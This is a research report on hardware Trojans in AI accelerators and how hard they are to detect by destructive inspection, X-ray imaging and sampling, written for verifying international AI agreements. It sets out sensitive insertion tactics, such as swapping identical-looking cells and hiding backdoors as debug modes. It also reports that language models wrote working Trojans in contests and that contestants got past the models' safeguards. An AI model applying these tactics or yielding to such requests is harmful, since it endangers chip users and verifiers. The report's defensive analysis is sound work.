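Another team, led from KU Leuven and the University of Birmingham, announced a similar attack called Battering RAM the same month. It used a device costing about $50 and worked on servers with an older type of memory. In response to the attacks, Intel and AMD said their protections were not meant to cover this kind of physical access. NVIDIA's threat model also excludes it.

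That exclusion may be acceptable to a customer who trusts the data center's staff and worries mainly about hackers. It is a much bigger problem for an international agreement, because the Prover owns the building and can work on the machines in private for years. *Hardware-Enabled Mechanisms for Verifying Responsible AI Development* (O'Gara, Kulp and colleagues, 2025), which drew on a workshop of hardware security, AI and policy researchers, lists protection against physical attacks, potentially by states, as an open challenge.

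## Can chips be opened and compared with their design?

A laboratory can open a chip, photograph its circuits and compare them with the layout that the designer sent to the foundry. In the most complete public test, researchers found 37 of 40 planted changes in chips made at 28 to 90 nanometers. This method can find a Trojan without triggering it or measuring its tiny power use. But it destroys the chip, and nobody seems to have published an inspection of a whole leading-edge accelerator.

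### How a laboratory opens a chip

A chip's transistors lie in the silicon at the bottom, beneath layers of metal wiring. In delayering, a laboratory polishes or etches away the top layer, photographs what is underneath, and repeats this until it reaches the transistors. Baker and colleagues note that the semiconductor industry already does this to find out why chips fail and to gather evidence for intellectual property lawsuits.

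The photographs come from a scanning electron microscope, which sweeps a beam of electrons across the surface and can show details a few nanometers wide. The electrons don't travel far into the material, according to *New X-ray world record*, an announcement from the Paul Scherrer Institute, a Swiss research center. The microscope therefore shows only the surface, and the laboratory has to remove each layer to see the next.

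Each photograph covers a tiny area, so software joins thousands of them into one picture of the layer and lines it up with the layout. The inspector can then look for shapes that differ. With pictures of every layer, software can also trace the wires and reconstruct the netlist.

A cheaper method checks only the logic gates. The laboratory removes silicon from the back of the chip until the gates are visible, leaving the wiring in place. The resulting image shows which gates are present, but it would not reveal an attack that only rerouted a wire in the upper layers.

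### A test on four chips

*Red Team vs. Blue Team* (Puschner, Moos and colleagues, 2023) used the second method. Thorben Moos had designed several chips during his doctoral research and had them manufactured, so the team had both the chips and their layouts. They chose four of these chips, made at 90, 65, 40 and 28 nanometers. The German Federal Criminal Police Office also took part.

A "red team" made ten changes to each chip's layout, and a "blue team" had to find them without knowing what or where they were. The red team changed the layouts because nobody can add a gate to a finished chip, as Ruhr University Bochum's *Detecting Manipulations in Microchips* explains. This didn't affect the blue team's task, which was to find places where the chip and the layout differed.

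Four of the changes for each chip imitated added cells. In these, the chip had a working cell where the altered layout showed only filler, the blank cells that fill gaps. The other six imitated replaced cells, where the chip had one type of gate and the layout showed another. The 40 changes affected about 0.001 percent of the cells on the four chips.

The blue team ground away most of the silicon with a computer-controlled milling machine, dissolved the rest with choline hydroxide, and photographed the exposed cells with an electron microscope. The picture of the 65-nanometer chip alone consists of 4,225 photographs. Small errors in joining the photographs slightly distorted the pictures, which made them hard to line up with the layouts.

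To find added cells, the software looked for vias, the small vertical connections between layers, which appear as bright dots and shouldn't be present in filler cells. To find replaced cells, it compared each cell with a reference picture of the type named in the layout. If two types looked similar overall, it compared the positions of their vias.

| | 90 nm | 65 nm | 40 nm | 28 nm |
|---|---|---|---|---|
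| Cells on the chip | 453,850 | 571,060 | 917,819 | 1,467,851 |
| Area photographed | 2.09 mm² | 1.85 mm² | 1.05 mm² | 0.96 mm² |
| Added cells found | 4 of 4 | 4 of 4 | 4 of 4 | 4 of 4 |
| Replaced cells found | 6 of 6 | 6 of 6 | 6 of 6 | 3 of 6 |
| False alarms | 136 | 6 | 15 | 360 |
| Microscope time | 34 hours | 23 hours | 53 hours | 36 hours |

The comparison took the software another two to five hours per chip. Taking the photographs requires advanced laboratory equipment, but ordinary computers are enough to analyze them, according to Walendy, e7p and Becker's talk about the project, *Unlocking Hardware Security*. The team published its images and code so that others could try to improve the results.

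The software raised 517 false alarms in total, 161 of them caused by dust or debris on the chips. The university's announcement rounds this to 500, among "more than 1.5 million" cells, while the team's own counts add up to 3.41 million cells. Even with 1.5 million cells, the software wrongly flagged only about one in 2,900, and a person could look through 517 pictures fairly quickly.

The results for the three older processes are good. The 28-nanometer result is harder to interpret because only six cells were replaced, and finding three of them is consistent with a true detection rate anywhere between about 12 and 88 percent. The red team also chose its changes at random, whereas a real attacker could pick replacement cells that look like the originals. But a working Trojan may need several altered cells, and the inspector has to find only one of them to become suspicious.

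### Why was the 28-nanometer chip harder?

One reason was that the pictures of the 28-nanometer chip had more noise and less contrast, and a speck of dust or a hair could hide a whole row of cells. The team suggested using a clean room, electron microscopes designed for photographing chips, and machine learning.

Dorschel and colleagues, who include several members of the original team, later got better results from the same photographs. They combined 50 examples of each cell type to work out where its vias should be, which removed most of the noise. Their software then checked whether each cell on the chip looked more like a different type than the one in the layout. It found all 24 replaced cells, including the three the first method had missed.

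The new method reduced false alarms about replaced cells from 343 to 91 on the 28-nanometer chip and from 136 to 30 on the 90-nanometer chip. But false alarms rose from 6 to more than 5,000 on the 65-nanometer chip, because the software misidentified bright spots in the images as vias. The team recommends using both methods together. Analyzing the 28-nanometer chip took a little over a day on a laptop, including two to four hours of manual work.

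A second problem is that some cells with different functions look alike, and better software can't tell them apart. Dorschel and colleagues used such cells in their Trojan designs. The 28-nanometer cell library had five pairs with identical via patterns. Most of these pairs consisted of an inverter, which reverses its input, and a buffer, which passes it on unchanged. The 90- and 40-nanometer libraries each had one such pair, and the 65-nanometer library had none. If an attacker swaps the cells in such a pair, a sharper image of the same kind won't reveal the change either.

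Even the cells that weren't identical resembled each other more at 28 nanometers. On a scale where 1 means identical via patterns, the average pair scored 0.5, compared with 0.35 to 0.37 in the older libraries. Dorschel and colleagues expect the trend to continue on newer processes, where cells are more tightly packed and more regular. That is plausible, but they examined only one library per process and no process newer than 28 nanometers.

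An electron microscope set up to show dopants can reveal the dopant-level Trojan described earlier, and might also distinguish some of the identical pairs. Dorschel and colleagues expect that getting uniformly good pictures of this kind across a whole chip would be costly and difficult.

Designers can address this with much less overhead by avoiding cells that look alike. In a test on a small 28-nanometer processor, leaving out nine cell types increased the chip's area by 0.013 percent and its power use by 0.022 percent. An attacker could still insert one of the banned cells, but it would look different from the cell it replaced. This only helps with future chips whose designers cooperate, and it doesn't stop an attacker who changes something other than the choice of cells.

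### From one square millimeter to a whole accelerator

The 28-nanometer chip had less than one square millimeter of circuitry to photograph. Each of the two dies in a Rubin GPU measures roughly 800 square millimeters. At the speed of the 2023 test, a single microscope would need about 3.4 years to photograph one layer of one die.

Chips made on a 3-nanometer process also need sharper images, which take longer to capture. Suppose each pixel covers one square nanometer and the microscope spends two microseconds on it. A square millimeter contains a trillion pixels, so imaging it would take 2 million seconds, or 23 days. One layer of an 800-square-millimeter die would take about 51 years and produce 800 terabytes of images at one byte per pixel. The upper wiring layers are coarser and would take less time, but the lower ones are nearly as fine as the transistors.

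These figures assume one microscope with one electron beam. A hundred microscopes could photograph the layer in about six months, so a rich government could solve this part of the problem by buying enough microscopes. It would still have to prepare very large, clean surfaces and interpret the pictures.

Larger chips would also produce more false alarms. At the rate of the 28-nanometer test, a chip with a billion cells would produce about 245,000, or about 62,000 with the method of Dorschel and colleagues. Checking a second chip could help to identify them, because dust is unlikely to land in the same place twice, while a Trojan in the masks would appear in the same place on every chip.

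### X-rays

X-rays can pass through a chip, so in principle an inspector could see every layer without removing any. The sample turns in the beam while a detector takes images from many angles, and a computer combines these images into a three-dimensional picture, as in a hospital CT scan.

No existing X-ray lens can focus sharply enough to show the smallest parts of a chip, so the most detailed scans use ptychography. The beam illuminates many overlapping spots on the sample, a detector records the pattern of X-rays scattered from each spot, and software calculates what structure would produce those patterns. The best results have come from synchrotrons, large research facilities that produce very intense X-rays.

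Researchers at the Paul Scherrer Institute reached a resolution of 15 nanometers with this method in 2017 and 4 nanometers in 2024. They improved the resolution by replacing long exposures with many short ones, which let software correct for a slight wobble in the beam. The sample in the 2024 scan came from an AMD processor, according to Flaherty's *4nm 3D chip X-ray sets world record*. *High-performance 4-nm-resolution X-ray tomography using burst ptychography* (2024) reports that the image showed the chip's structure down to individual transistors.

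The researchers destroyed the chip to make that scan, which is often called non-destructive. They used an ion beam to cut out a piece less than 5 micrometers wide, about a twentieth of the width of a human hair, and scanned only that piece. Collecting the data took 40 hours. Physics Today's *Imaging advance enables 3D maps of the smallest microchips* (2024) reported that an upgrade to the synchrotron could in theory reduce this to one hour.

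Other scans have covered larger areas in less detail. *Attentional Ptycho-Tomography (APT) for three-dimensional nanoscale X-ray imaging with minimal data acquisition* (2022) describes a scan of a sample of a 16-nanometer chip at Argonne National Laboratory in the United States. The sample measured 25 by 93 micrometers, and the scan took 12.5 hours. The voxels (three-dimensional pixels) in the final image were 14 nanometers wide, but the smallest visible detail may be larger than that.

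The researchers produced that picture by using a neural network, trained on images of similar chips, to double the number of pixels in each direction. This might be a problem in a search for Trojans, because a network trained on normal circuits could fill in a normal-looking detail where the real chip has an unusual one.

The table shows how long each method would take to cover an 800-square-millimeter die if it kept working at the same rate on one instrument.

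| Method | Level of detail | Area per scan | Time per scan | Time for 800 mm² |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Electron microscope, 28 nm chip (2023) | Enough to identify most cells, in one layer | 0.96 mm² | 36 hours | 3.4 years |
| X-rays, 16 nm chip (2022) | 14 nm voxels, all layers in the sample | 0.0023 mm² | 12.5 hours | About 490 years |
| X-rays, AMD processor (2024) | 4 nm resolution, all layers in the sample | Less than 0.00002 mm² | 40 hours | At least 186,000 years |

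Even at one hour per scan, the most detailed X-ray method would take more than 4,600 years to cover the die, which would have to be cut into 40 million pieces. X-rays are therefore useful for examining a suspicious spot but far too slow for searching a whole accelerator.

The Paul Scherrer Institute has also developed a version called laminography, which works on flat samples without cutting out a tiny piece. It imaged a 16-nanometer chip at a resolution of 18.9 nanometers. The method is closer to what a buyer would want, but according to Physics Today, even 15 nanometers is too coarse to show the transistors in modern chips.

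Preparing the sample can also make the chip unusable. In *BeST* (2026), researchers at the DESY research center in Hamburg exposed the die of a 40-nanometer microcontroller and thinned it from the back before scanning part of it with 8.8-nanometer voxels. An accelerator prepared this way would be unlikely to go back into a server.

Laboratories without a synchrotron have fewer options. *Using a 4-megapixel hybrid photon counting detector for fast, lab-based nanoscale x-ray* (2026) describes a scan of about 1,200 cubic micrometers of a 130-nanometer chip, equal to a cube roughly 11 micrometers wide. The scan took just over 10 hours, although the team estimates that less than two would have given a similar picture. Commercial X-ray scanners typically have resolutions between 300 nanometers and 1 micrometer, and the industry has no great options for quick, non-destructive scans finer than 500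 nanometers. Commercial scanners could still help detect tampering during packaging, because an extra die or a hidden component is far larger than the smallest details they can resolve.

### Can anyone verify a finished accelerator?

Two groups studying how governments could verify agreements on AI reached different conclusions in 2025. In *Verification for International AI Governance*, Harack, Trager and colleagues argue that verifying a finished chip doesn't appear technically feasible beyond a certain level of complexity. No known technique can image tens of billions of transistors in dozens of layers without destroying the chip, so a government couldn't use the chips it inspected this way. They are also unsure whether destructive methods could fully map such a chip.

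Their second argument is that nobody knows how to prove that two chips are identical. A government could take dozens of chips apart and find them all clean, but this wouldn't guarantee that the rest were clean.

Harack and colleagues accept that inspectors can reliably image single-layer chips made on much older processes, and they call for research into the limits of this method. The 2023 test suggests that it works well beyond single-layer chips, at least for checking the cells. For advanced chips, Harack and colleagues think that rival governments would have to jointly monitor design and manufacturing. They expect strong resistance because this monitoring could reveal the trade secrets of companies such as NVIDIA and TSMC.

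Baker and colleagues are more optimistic. They propose that the Verifier take a random sample of chips, strip and scan them layer by layer, compare each with its claimed layout, and then check that the layout matches the claimed circuit. They call this work challenging but outline several ways to speed it up.

The Verifier could take many copies of the chip, strip each one down to a different layer, and photograph all the layers at once with microscopes. Several laboratories could divide the samples between them, and many electron beams could share the work within each layer. Baker and colleagues point out that some mask-making machines already have 260,000 beams. Those machines draw patterns rather than photograph them, so they show that this many beams can work together, but they aren't inspection tools that a Verifier could buy.

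The Verifier could save the most time by scanning only critical parts, such as the block that holds the chip's keys. At one nanometer per pixel, a block of one square millimeter would take 23 days per layer on a single microscope, compared with 51 years for the whole die. Baker and colleagues also think a partial scan may reveal analog Trojans, such as A2, if it covers the right area.

Comparing a chip with its design works best if the chip has a small, separate security block, and Baker and colleagues report that leading AI chips such as NVIDIA's don't have one. NVIDIA's GPUs use a processor with broader functions, so an inspector would have more to examine, including its connections to the rest of the chip. Inspecting a security block also reveals little about whether someone has tampered with the parts that handle model weights, such as the memory controllers.

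The two groups disagree less than they seem to, because Harack and colleagues say that random inspections might work if a cheater had to alter many chips. They consider inspections hopeless if altering a single chip is enough, for example because that chip gives an outsider access to unencrypted data from a whole group of connected chips.

Baker and colleagues are mainly concerned with rules on AI projects that use thousands of chips for months. Hiding such a project by altering chips would probably require altering many of them, so a random sample would have a good chance of including one. But a thief who wanted to steal a model might need to alter only one chip, and the pessimism of Harack and colleagues is justified for that threat. Their view also fits current practice better, since the faster methods that Baker and colleagues propose remain largely untested on advanced chips.

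### How many chips would an inspector have to destroy?

Suppose a fraction *p* of a large supply of chips contains a backdoor, and an inspector who opens an altered chip always detects it. The chance that *n* randomly chosen chips are all clean is (1 − *p*)<sup>*n*</sup>. For at least a 95 percent chance of finding an altered chip, this must be at most 0.05, so *n* ≥ ln(0.05) / ln(1 − *p*).

If 1 percent of the chips are altered, the inspector needs to sample 299. If one in 10,000 is altered, the number rises to 29,956. The formula assumes that the supply is much larger than the sample. In a batch of 100,000 chips with ten altered ones, about 25,900 would be enough.

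If only one chip in a batch of 100,000 has been altered, the chance of finding it is the share of the batch that the inspector opens. To be 95 percent confident of finding it, the inspector would have to destroy 95,000 chips, leaving 5,000 for use.

Baker and colleagues use a price of $30,000 for an NVIDIA H100, based on a 2023 report.

| Altered chips | Chips destroyed for 95 percent confidence | Value at $30,000 each |
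|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | 299 | $9 million |
| 1 in 10,000 | 29,956 | $899 million |
| 1 chip in a batch of 100,000 | 95,000 | $2.85 billion |

Newer accelerators may cost more, and each additional $10,000 per chip would add about $3 million to the first figure and $300 million to the second. The figures exclude laboratory work, which would probably cost far more than the chips if inspectors had to photograph every layer completely.

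Destroying 299 chips, worth about $9 million, would be acceptable for a major agreement, since 100,000 accelerators at this price cost $3 billion. Destroying 29,956 would be much harder to justify, because that is about 40 percent of the Rubin GPUs that NVIDIA ships in a month. But if all 299 chips in the smaller sample are clean, a supply of 100,000 could still contain nearly 1,000 altered ones.

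The sample can be much smaller if the inspector is looking only for changes to the masks, because one thoroughly examined chip could reveal them. A foundry could try to avoid detection by using a second, clean set of masks for most of the chips. But an interviewee with manufacturing experience told Baker and colleagues that many people at the company would normally know about such a change, because it requires several approvals and leaves a paper trail. Large samples matter more for tampering during packaging or delivery, which may affect only a few units.

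Stripping each chip to a different layer works well for detecting altered masks but badly for detecting changes made to only a few chips. Suppose a chip has 16 layers to examine and a backdoor shows up in only one of them. The laboratory would then have only a 1-in-16 chance of stripping an altered chip to the right layer. If 1 percent of chips were altered, the inspector would need 4,792 chips, worth about $144 million, to be as confident as after fully examining 299.

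The sample must also be larger if the inspector misses some changes. An inspector who notices only half of the altered chips needs to examine 598 chips instead of 299. No sample is large enough if the attacker has swapped two cells that look identical under the microscope.

The inspector must choose chips randomly and unpredictably, because a supplier that knew which chips would be taken could make sure those were clean. The inspector also has to protect the remaining chips afterward, because a clean sample provides no evidence about later tampering.

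### What if the design contains the backdoor?

All of these comparisons need a correct layout. Puschner and colleagues assume that the original layout is free of backdoors and that the threat comes from manufacturing and transport. Dorschel and colleagues make the same assumption. This assumption suits a company that designed its own chip and wants to check the foundry's work.

Buyers of accelerators are in a weaker position because they first need a copy of the layout, which is among the designer's most valuable secrets. Baker and colleagues suggest that disclosure may harm companies less than it seems, because much of the design information for leading AI chips has reportedly already been stolen.

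A Verifier who has the layout but distrusts the designer must also show that the design itself has no backdoor, as Baker and colleagues point out. They list one necessary step, checking whether a scanned layout matches the design code, as an open research problem. Even if researchers solve it, the check won't reveal a backdoor that the designer put in the code, because the code, layout and finished chip will all match. Someone must still read or test the code, with the difficulties described in the previous section.

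## Does the complexity of leading-edge chips keep attackers out?

Complexity makes it hard for someone at a foundry to add a useful backdoor to a leading-edge chip. It does much less to stop an attacker who works on the design, and may even help that attacker by providing more places to hide a malicious change.

Complexity might keep attackers out because tampering with a leading-edge chip at the foundry takes several difficult steps. The attacker has to find the right wires among billions, fit new circuits into a crowded layout, keep the chip fast enough to pass its tests and get the change onto the masks. Only a few companies can make these chips, so the attacker also has to do all this inside one of them without alerting colleagues. Researchers have tested the difficulty of some of these steps much more thoroughly than others.

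### Finding the right wires

A backdoor that steals a key has to connect to the wires that carry the key. In a Rubin GPU, the attacker might have to find a few hundred unlabeled wires among hundreds of billions of transistors.

Working out which wires matter may be the hardest step technically, but the best-known experiments did not include it. Yang and colleagues built the A2 backdoor into a processor they had laid out themselves. *An Extensible Framework for Quantifying the Coverage of Defenses Against Untrusted Foundries* assumes the attacker already knows which wires matter, either from an accomplice on the design team or from reverse engineering the layout.

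An attacker with an accomplice could avoid most of the search. The stolen design files that Baker and colleagues mention would also help, because an attacker with the design code can look up a signal by name and then only has to work out where the design software put it.

Complexity protects a chip's secrets better than its reliability, because attackers who just want to break the chip can find a target more easily. The clock signal goes to almost every storage cell, so its wiring is one of the most recognizable structures in a layout. An accelerator also repeats the same arithmetic units thousands of times, and an attacker who wants to corrupt results at random could choose any of them.

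### Making room in the layout

*An Extensible Framework* also describes software that measures how much room a layout leaves for a Trojan. Designers place cells on a grid of small sites, some of which stay free. Moving existing cells to make more room is extremely difficult for a foundry attacker, because each move forces others and may make the chip too slow. The attacker therefore needs a large enough gap, an exposed stretch of the target wire, and a short enough route between them.

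The software counts the combinations of gap and target wire that would suit a particular Trojan. The team tried it with four Trojans from earlier research.

| Trojan | Added cells | Sites needed | Must keep up with the chip's clock? |
|---|---|---|---|
| A2 | 2 | 20 | No |
| Circuit that gives a program extra privileges | 25 | 342 | Yes |
| Digital version of A2 | 91 | 1,444 | Yes |
| Circuit that leaks an encryption key | 187 | 2,553 | Yes |

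The team produced 60 layouts of the OR1200, the small processor used for A2, with different densities, clock speeds and signal timings. Packing the cells more tightly left fewer large gaps, but some remained even in the best case. Filling 90 percent of the sites also made it harder to get the designers' own circuit to run at full speed.

The team also tested a defense that fills the gaps nearest to sensitive wires with cells an attacker can't secretly remove. It reduced the number of possible attacks on the processor and on two small accelerators, one for encryption and one for signal processing, but didn't eliminate them. Across the study, even the defenses that worked left tens to thousands of ways to insert a Trojan.

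All of these layouts used a 45-nanometer process. Adding circuitry to a leading-edge accelerator is probably harder in some ways, but the chip has far more space in total. A chip with 10 billion sites, 99 percent of them filled by cells, would still have 100 million free sites, about 39,000 times as many as the key-leaking Trojan needs. The attacker's problem is finding a large enough gap close to the right wire.

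In *Trojan Insertion versus Layout Defenses for Modern ICs*, Knechtel, Eslami and colleagues tested this with a contest on chip layouts for a much newer, 7-nanometer process. Four teams, with 23 chip designers in total, tried to leave no room for a Trojan, and three experts tried to insert one anyway. The defenders spent an estimated 3,240 hours and the attackers 1,080. Even the highly optimized layouts had some weaknesses that the attackers could exploit.

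The contest is the best evidence that a dense modern layout doesn't keep out a skilled attacker. The attackers' 1,080 hours come to about nine working weeks each, well within the resources that RAND assigns to a criminal group (OC3). The organizers made the task harder than a real attack by banning filler cells, which real chips contain and an attacker can replace without disturbing anything. But they also made it easier by telling the attackers which parts of each chip were sensitive and how fast its signals had to travel.

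*SCARF* (Eslami, Ghasempouri and Pagliarini, 2024) proposes filling the gaps with circuits that monitor the chip for incorrect behavior while it runs. Its full set of defenses typically increased a chip's area and power use by less than 20 percent. That may be acceptable in a small security chip, but even a 10 percent increase in power use would add 100 watts to an accelerator that draws 1,000. *SCARF* also says that nobody can completely prevent Trojan insertion in practice.

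Filling the gaps would not stop an attacker who swaps existing cells, as Dorschel and colleagues did.

### Staying within the chip's limits

A Trojan can slow the chip down enough to be detected. A2 added a delay of about 1.2 picoseconds, which was negligible in its slow processor but would take up 0.24 percent of each 500-picosecond clock cycle in a 2-gigahertz chip. That is still small, but it could cause errors if the affected wire is on one of the chip's slowest paths. A Trojan far from its target needs a longer wire, which adds more delay.

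A small Trojan's power use is less of a problem for the attacker, because a large chip draws so much power that the Trojan's share is hard to measure.

The attacker also has to follow the foundry's design rules, such as the minimum distance between two wires. *An Extensible Framework* notes that these rules become more complicated with each new process. An attacker can satisfy the rules for cells by copying cells already in the layout, but has to find a legal path for each new wire.

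Ordinary design software can do much of this work. It has a standard procedure for late corrections, called an engineering change order, which places new cells and routes their wires while changing little of the existing layout. Knechtel and colleagues note that researchers have recently used this procedure to insert Trojans automatically, whereas earlier work usually assumed that the attacker would insert them by hand.

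### Paying for masks and getting past colleagues

Common estimates put the cost of a complete leading-edge mask set at tens of millions of dollars, more than the $10 million budget RAND assigns to a standard operation by a leading state (OC4).

But the attacker may not need a complete set of masks. Suppose a chip needs 80 masks that cost $30 million altogether. Replacing ten would cost about $3.75 million at the average price, though probably more in practice because a Trojan needs changes to the finest and most expensive layers. If the attacker alters the layout before mask production begins, the extra cost is close to zero because the customer is already paying for the masks. Mask costs are therefore mainly an obstacle to attackers who act after the masks are made, or who want a clean set as well as an altered one.

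Getting past coworkers is harder. The interviewee with manufacturing experience told Baker et al. that many people at the company would normally know about a mask change. A rogue engineer would have to deceive them, recruit them or disguise the change as a routine correction.

The attacker also has little time. *An Extensible Framework* puts the usual time from receiving a layout to delivering chips at three months, and the foundry has to make the masks near the start of that period. A chip that goes through several revisions would give the attacker more time, because work on the first version could prepare for an attack on a later one.

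It is unclear how well a foundry's checks would work against a determined insider. Knechtel and colleagues acknowledge that it is hard to prove a rogue engineer could insert a Trojan without disturbing the foundry's tight schedule and rigorous checks. Their contest used layout files, so it couldn't test whether an engineer could do this. The dozen earlier studies they compare with their own all used processes of 28 nanometers or older.

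An outsider can't avoid these checks by building a separate factory. *An Extensible Framework* cites an estimate that a leading-edge plant cost $15 billion to $20 billion in 2020. But with so few foundries, each one makes chips for many companies, which makes it a more attractive target.

Internal approvals offer less protection if the foundry's management is behind the attack, or if a government forces the foundry to cooperate. Some employees would still have to know, and one of them might talk. Hicks warned in Semiconductor Engineering that moving production to the United States would not remove the threat, because spies can work there too and employees can be pressured.

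### Most of these hurdles disappear at the design stage

An attacker who changes the design code before the company produces the layout avoids nearly all of this work.

| Hurdle at the foundry | The same step at the design stage |
|---|---|
| Find the target wires | The code names the signals and shows what they do |
| Find free space | The design software makes room for the Trojan along with everything else |
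| Meet the timing limits and design rules | The software adjusts the layout until the whole design meets them |
| Change the masks | The original masks contain the Trojan, and the chip company pays for them |
| Avoid alerting foundry staff | The foundry correctly manufactures the layout it received |

The attacker still has to get the code past reviewers and validation engineers. Complexity makes malicious code harder for them to catch, because no single person can understand all the code in a modern accelerator. It also makes tampering harder for inspectors to find in finished chips.

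Tampering is even easier for suppliers of bought-in blocks, because they know their own product thoroughly. A supplier's engineer would not need to know how the rest of the GPU worked to tamper with a memory controller, so the complexity of the whole chip is almost irrelevant to that attack.

An attacker may also need to understand only one small part of the chip. Someone who wants the keys in the root of trust, for example, can ignore the arithmetic units. Publishing the design of a root of trust helps reviewers, but it also helps attackers. An attacker at the foundry could search the layout for the published circuit, which should be easier than working out the purpose of an unknown one.

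### Complexity as cover

Large chips contain many circuits that are inactive most of the time, and a Trojan can look like one of them. Best told Semiconductor Engineering that the more complicated a chip is, the harder it is to get everything working without a substantial number of debug modes. These modes give engineers extra access while they look for faults. An attacker could hide a backdoor among them, or leave a real debug mode unlocked and call it an oversight. The ProASIC3 dispute shows how hard it can be to tell a backdoor from a debug mode afterward.

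Small physical differences between systems can also help an attacker. Hicks said his laboratory has Trojans whose trigger depends on each system's analog behavior, such as its voltages. If an investigator learned how to trigger one of them on one system, the same steps would not work on another system with the same Trojan.

### Can AI replace the attacker's expertise?

AI models can now supply much of the skill that a design-stage attacker needs. New York University tested this with the AI Hardware Attack Challenge, part of its annual student-run cybersecurity event, CSAW. Under the 2023 rules, teams used generative AI to add a vulnerability to an open-source chip design and then demonstrated its effects. Teams scored more points if the AI did more of the work, and extra points if the vulnerability evaded existing tests or security scanners.

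NYU researchers Blocklove, Pearce and Karri studied two years of the contest in *Lowering the Bar*. According to NYU Tandon's news page *Hammond Pearce*, the targets included processors and encryption accelerators. The AI-written Trojans gave unauthorized access to memory, leaked encryption keys or crashed the chip under certain conditions. The most effective entries were automated tools that found a suitable place in the code, wrote a Trojan and inserted it with little human help.

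Two entries came from undergraduate teams with minimal knowledge of chip design or security. Both teams produced vulnerabilities that rated medium to high severity on standard scoring systems. Contestants also found it relatively easy to get around the models' safeguards against malicious requests.

The contest shows that beginners can produce a working Trojan with AI, but not that they could get one into a commercial accelerator, because the organizers let them choose from public designs and change the code freely. At a chip company, they would first need access to the code and would then have to get their changes past other engineers.

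*Unleashing GHOST* (Faruque, Jamieson and colleagues, 2024) tested how often three language models could add working Trojans to three small designs: a memory, an encryption circuit and a serial port. GPT-4 did best, succeeding in about 89 percent of attempts. A machine-learning detector missed every Trojan that design software could turn into a circuit, but this is a weak test of detection because the team used only one detector.

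GPT-4 dates from 2023, and current models are far more capable. NYU's contest has also become harder. The 2025 final used OpenTitan, an open-source root of trust, according to RPI's *Team TitanBreakers Places Third in 2025 CSAW AI Hardware Attack Challenges* (2025). The team, from Rensselaer Polytechnic Institute and the University of Texas at Dallas, searched OpenTitan's documentation and code for places where it handled secrets or raised alarms. The students used language models to draft tests and small malicious changes, then checked these by hand. They found four exploitable bugs and inserted working Trojans. This supports the idea that an attacker can concentrate on a small security block, though a hardware security professor mentored the team.

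CSAW's *AI Hardware Attack Challenge 2026* (2026) describes a qualifying round in which contestants no longer received readable code. Students had two weeks to reverse-engineer the file that configures an FPGA, work out what the design does and add a Trojan. The rules require AI to write the entire Trojan and the attack that uses it.

Reverse-engineering this file resembles the foundry attacker's search for the right wires, although the design is far smaller than an accelerator. If AI becomes good at this on large designs, one of the main technical hurdles at the foundry will be much lower. In July 2026, researchers at Texas A&M University held a related contest, SETH Lab's *Autonomous LLM Silicon Red-Teaming & Hardware Exploitation Challenge*, to test whether AI can break a chip's security before the design reaches a factory.

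Defenders can also use AI, but their best results may depend on having a clean version of the design. In *AttackonCTF*, Rostami, Singh and colleagues (2026) found that language models detected 83 percent of the flaws that organizers had planted in designs for a hardware security contest. They did this by spotting differences between versions of the code rather than by reasoning about security. When the team rewrote 10 percent of the code without changing what it did, detection accuracy fell by 50 percent.

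That shortcut spoils a contest, but it could help a chip company. If the company keeps every earlier version of its own code, it could use AI to examine each change and the engineer's reason for making it. The company would have much less to compare if it bought a block whose first version already contained the Trojan.

### Which attackers does complexity stop?

At the foundry, complexity adds little protection against amateurs and lone professionals (OC1 and OC2), because they have no access to one. At the design stage, AI has removed much of the need for expertise, so the main obstacle is again access. An amateur who finds a way in, for example by contributing to an open-source block that a chip company uses, could do more damage than they could have a few years ago.

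Complexity hinders a rogue foundry engineer (OC3) more than any other attacker. The engineer has the layout and the right software, but probably doesn't know where the secrets are and can't openly ask. Stealing a particular key would therefore be very difficult, though making the chip fail would be much easier. An insider at the design company or a block supplier, also in OC3, faces few of these obstacles.

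Leading states (OC4 and OC5) can combine stolen design files, recruited employees and months of expert work. Complexity would raise their costs and force them to involve more people, any of whom could expose the operation. It probably wouldn't stop a top-priority operation with a willing foundry, although no public experiment has tested this on a leading-edge chip. A state that can compel the chip's designer to cooperate has an easier option, because the designer's own engineers can add the backdoor before the foundry receives the layout.

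## Why are older-node chips within reach of less skilled attackers?

Older-node chips are easier to study, cheaper to make and probably easier to alter after manufacture than leading-edge chips, so an attacker needs less skill and money at several steps. But the attacker still needs access to the design code, the layout or the finished chip, and an older process doesn't make that access easier to get.

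The age of a chip's manufacturing process and the complexity of its circuit are separate properties. Intel's Core 2 Duo was a complicated chip made on a 65-nanometer process that is now old, and a designer could put a very simple circuit on a 3-nanometer chip. Many older-node chips in use today are small, simple controllers. Some of their weaknesses come from the old process and some from the small size of the circuit.

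### Reading the circuit

Ken Shirriff, who blogs about the historic chips he takes apart, has shown that one person can learn a lot from an old chip. In *Standard cells*, Shirriff (2024) examined an Intel Pentium with 3.3 million transistors, made on a 600-nanometer process. He removed its four layers of metal wiring and photographed the silicon through a light microscope, using a lens dipped in oil to see finer details.

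The photographs were clear enough for him to locate each transistor, tell the two types apart by size, and follow the lowest layer of wiring between them. From these details, he identified simple logic gates and the circuits that store single bits. In a later post, *Interesting BiCMOS circuits in the Pentium, reverse-engineered* (2025), he analyzed circuits connected to the memory that holds constants such as π.

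Shirriff read only selected gates, and considered the whole Pentium too much for him to reverse-engineer in depth. A Rubin GPU has about 100,000 times as many transistors. His photographs were also slightly fuzzy, because the Pentium's 600-nanometer features are about the size of a wavelength of orange light. A light microscope can't separate details much smaller than 200 nanometers, so even a 65- or 90-nanometer chip requires an electron microscope.

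An advanced electron microscope costs hundreds of thousands of dollars, according to Flashbots, but renting one is much cheaper. The University of Florida's *Equipment Rates* lists a price for outside companies of $216.30 an hour for the first eight hours on one of its electron microscopes, then $63.85 an hour. Puschner and colleagues needed 23 hours of microscope time for their 65-nanometer chip. If the Florida microscope worked as fast, the same job would cost about $2,700, or $4,000 with a staff member helping throughout. Both figures are within the $10,000 budget of a lone professional (OC2).

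The attacker also has to prepare the chip and interpret the pictures, and few people have these skills. In *SoK*, Karadağ, Klix and colleagues (2026) reviewed 187 papers on hardware reverse engineering. They note that the field has no broad hobbyist community as software does, and that the need for skilled people and multi-million-dollar equipment limits its practical use mostly to national security and supply-chain checks. They tried to reuse the 30 published sets of tools and data but could reproduce the main results of only seven, because the rest were missing materials such as data. An amateur would have trouble repeating the published work, let alone adapting it to another chip.

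Well-equipped laboratories can also reverse-engineer much newer chips. According to *TroLL* (2023), the smallest node at which anyone had publicly done this for a whole chip was 14 nanometers. An older node therefore matters most to attackers who can't afford such a laboratory.

### Making a chip of one's own

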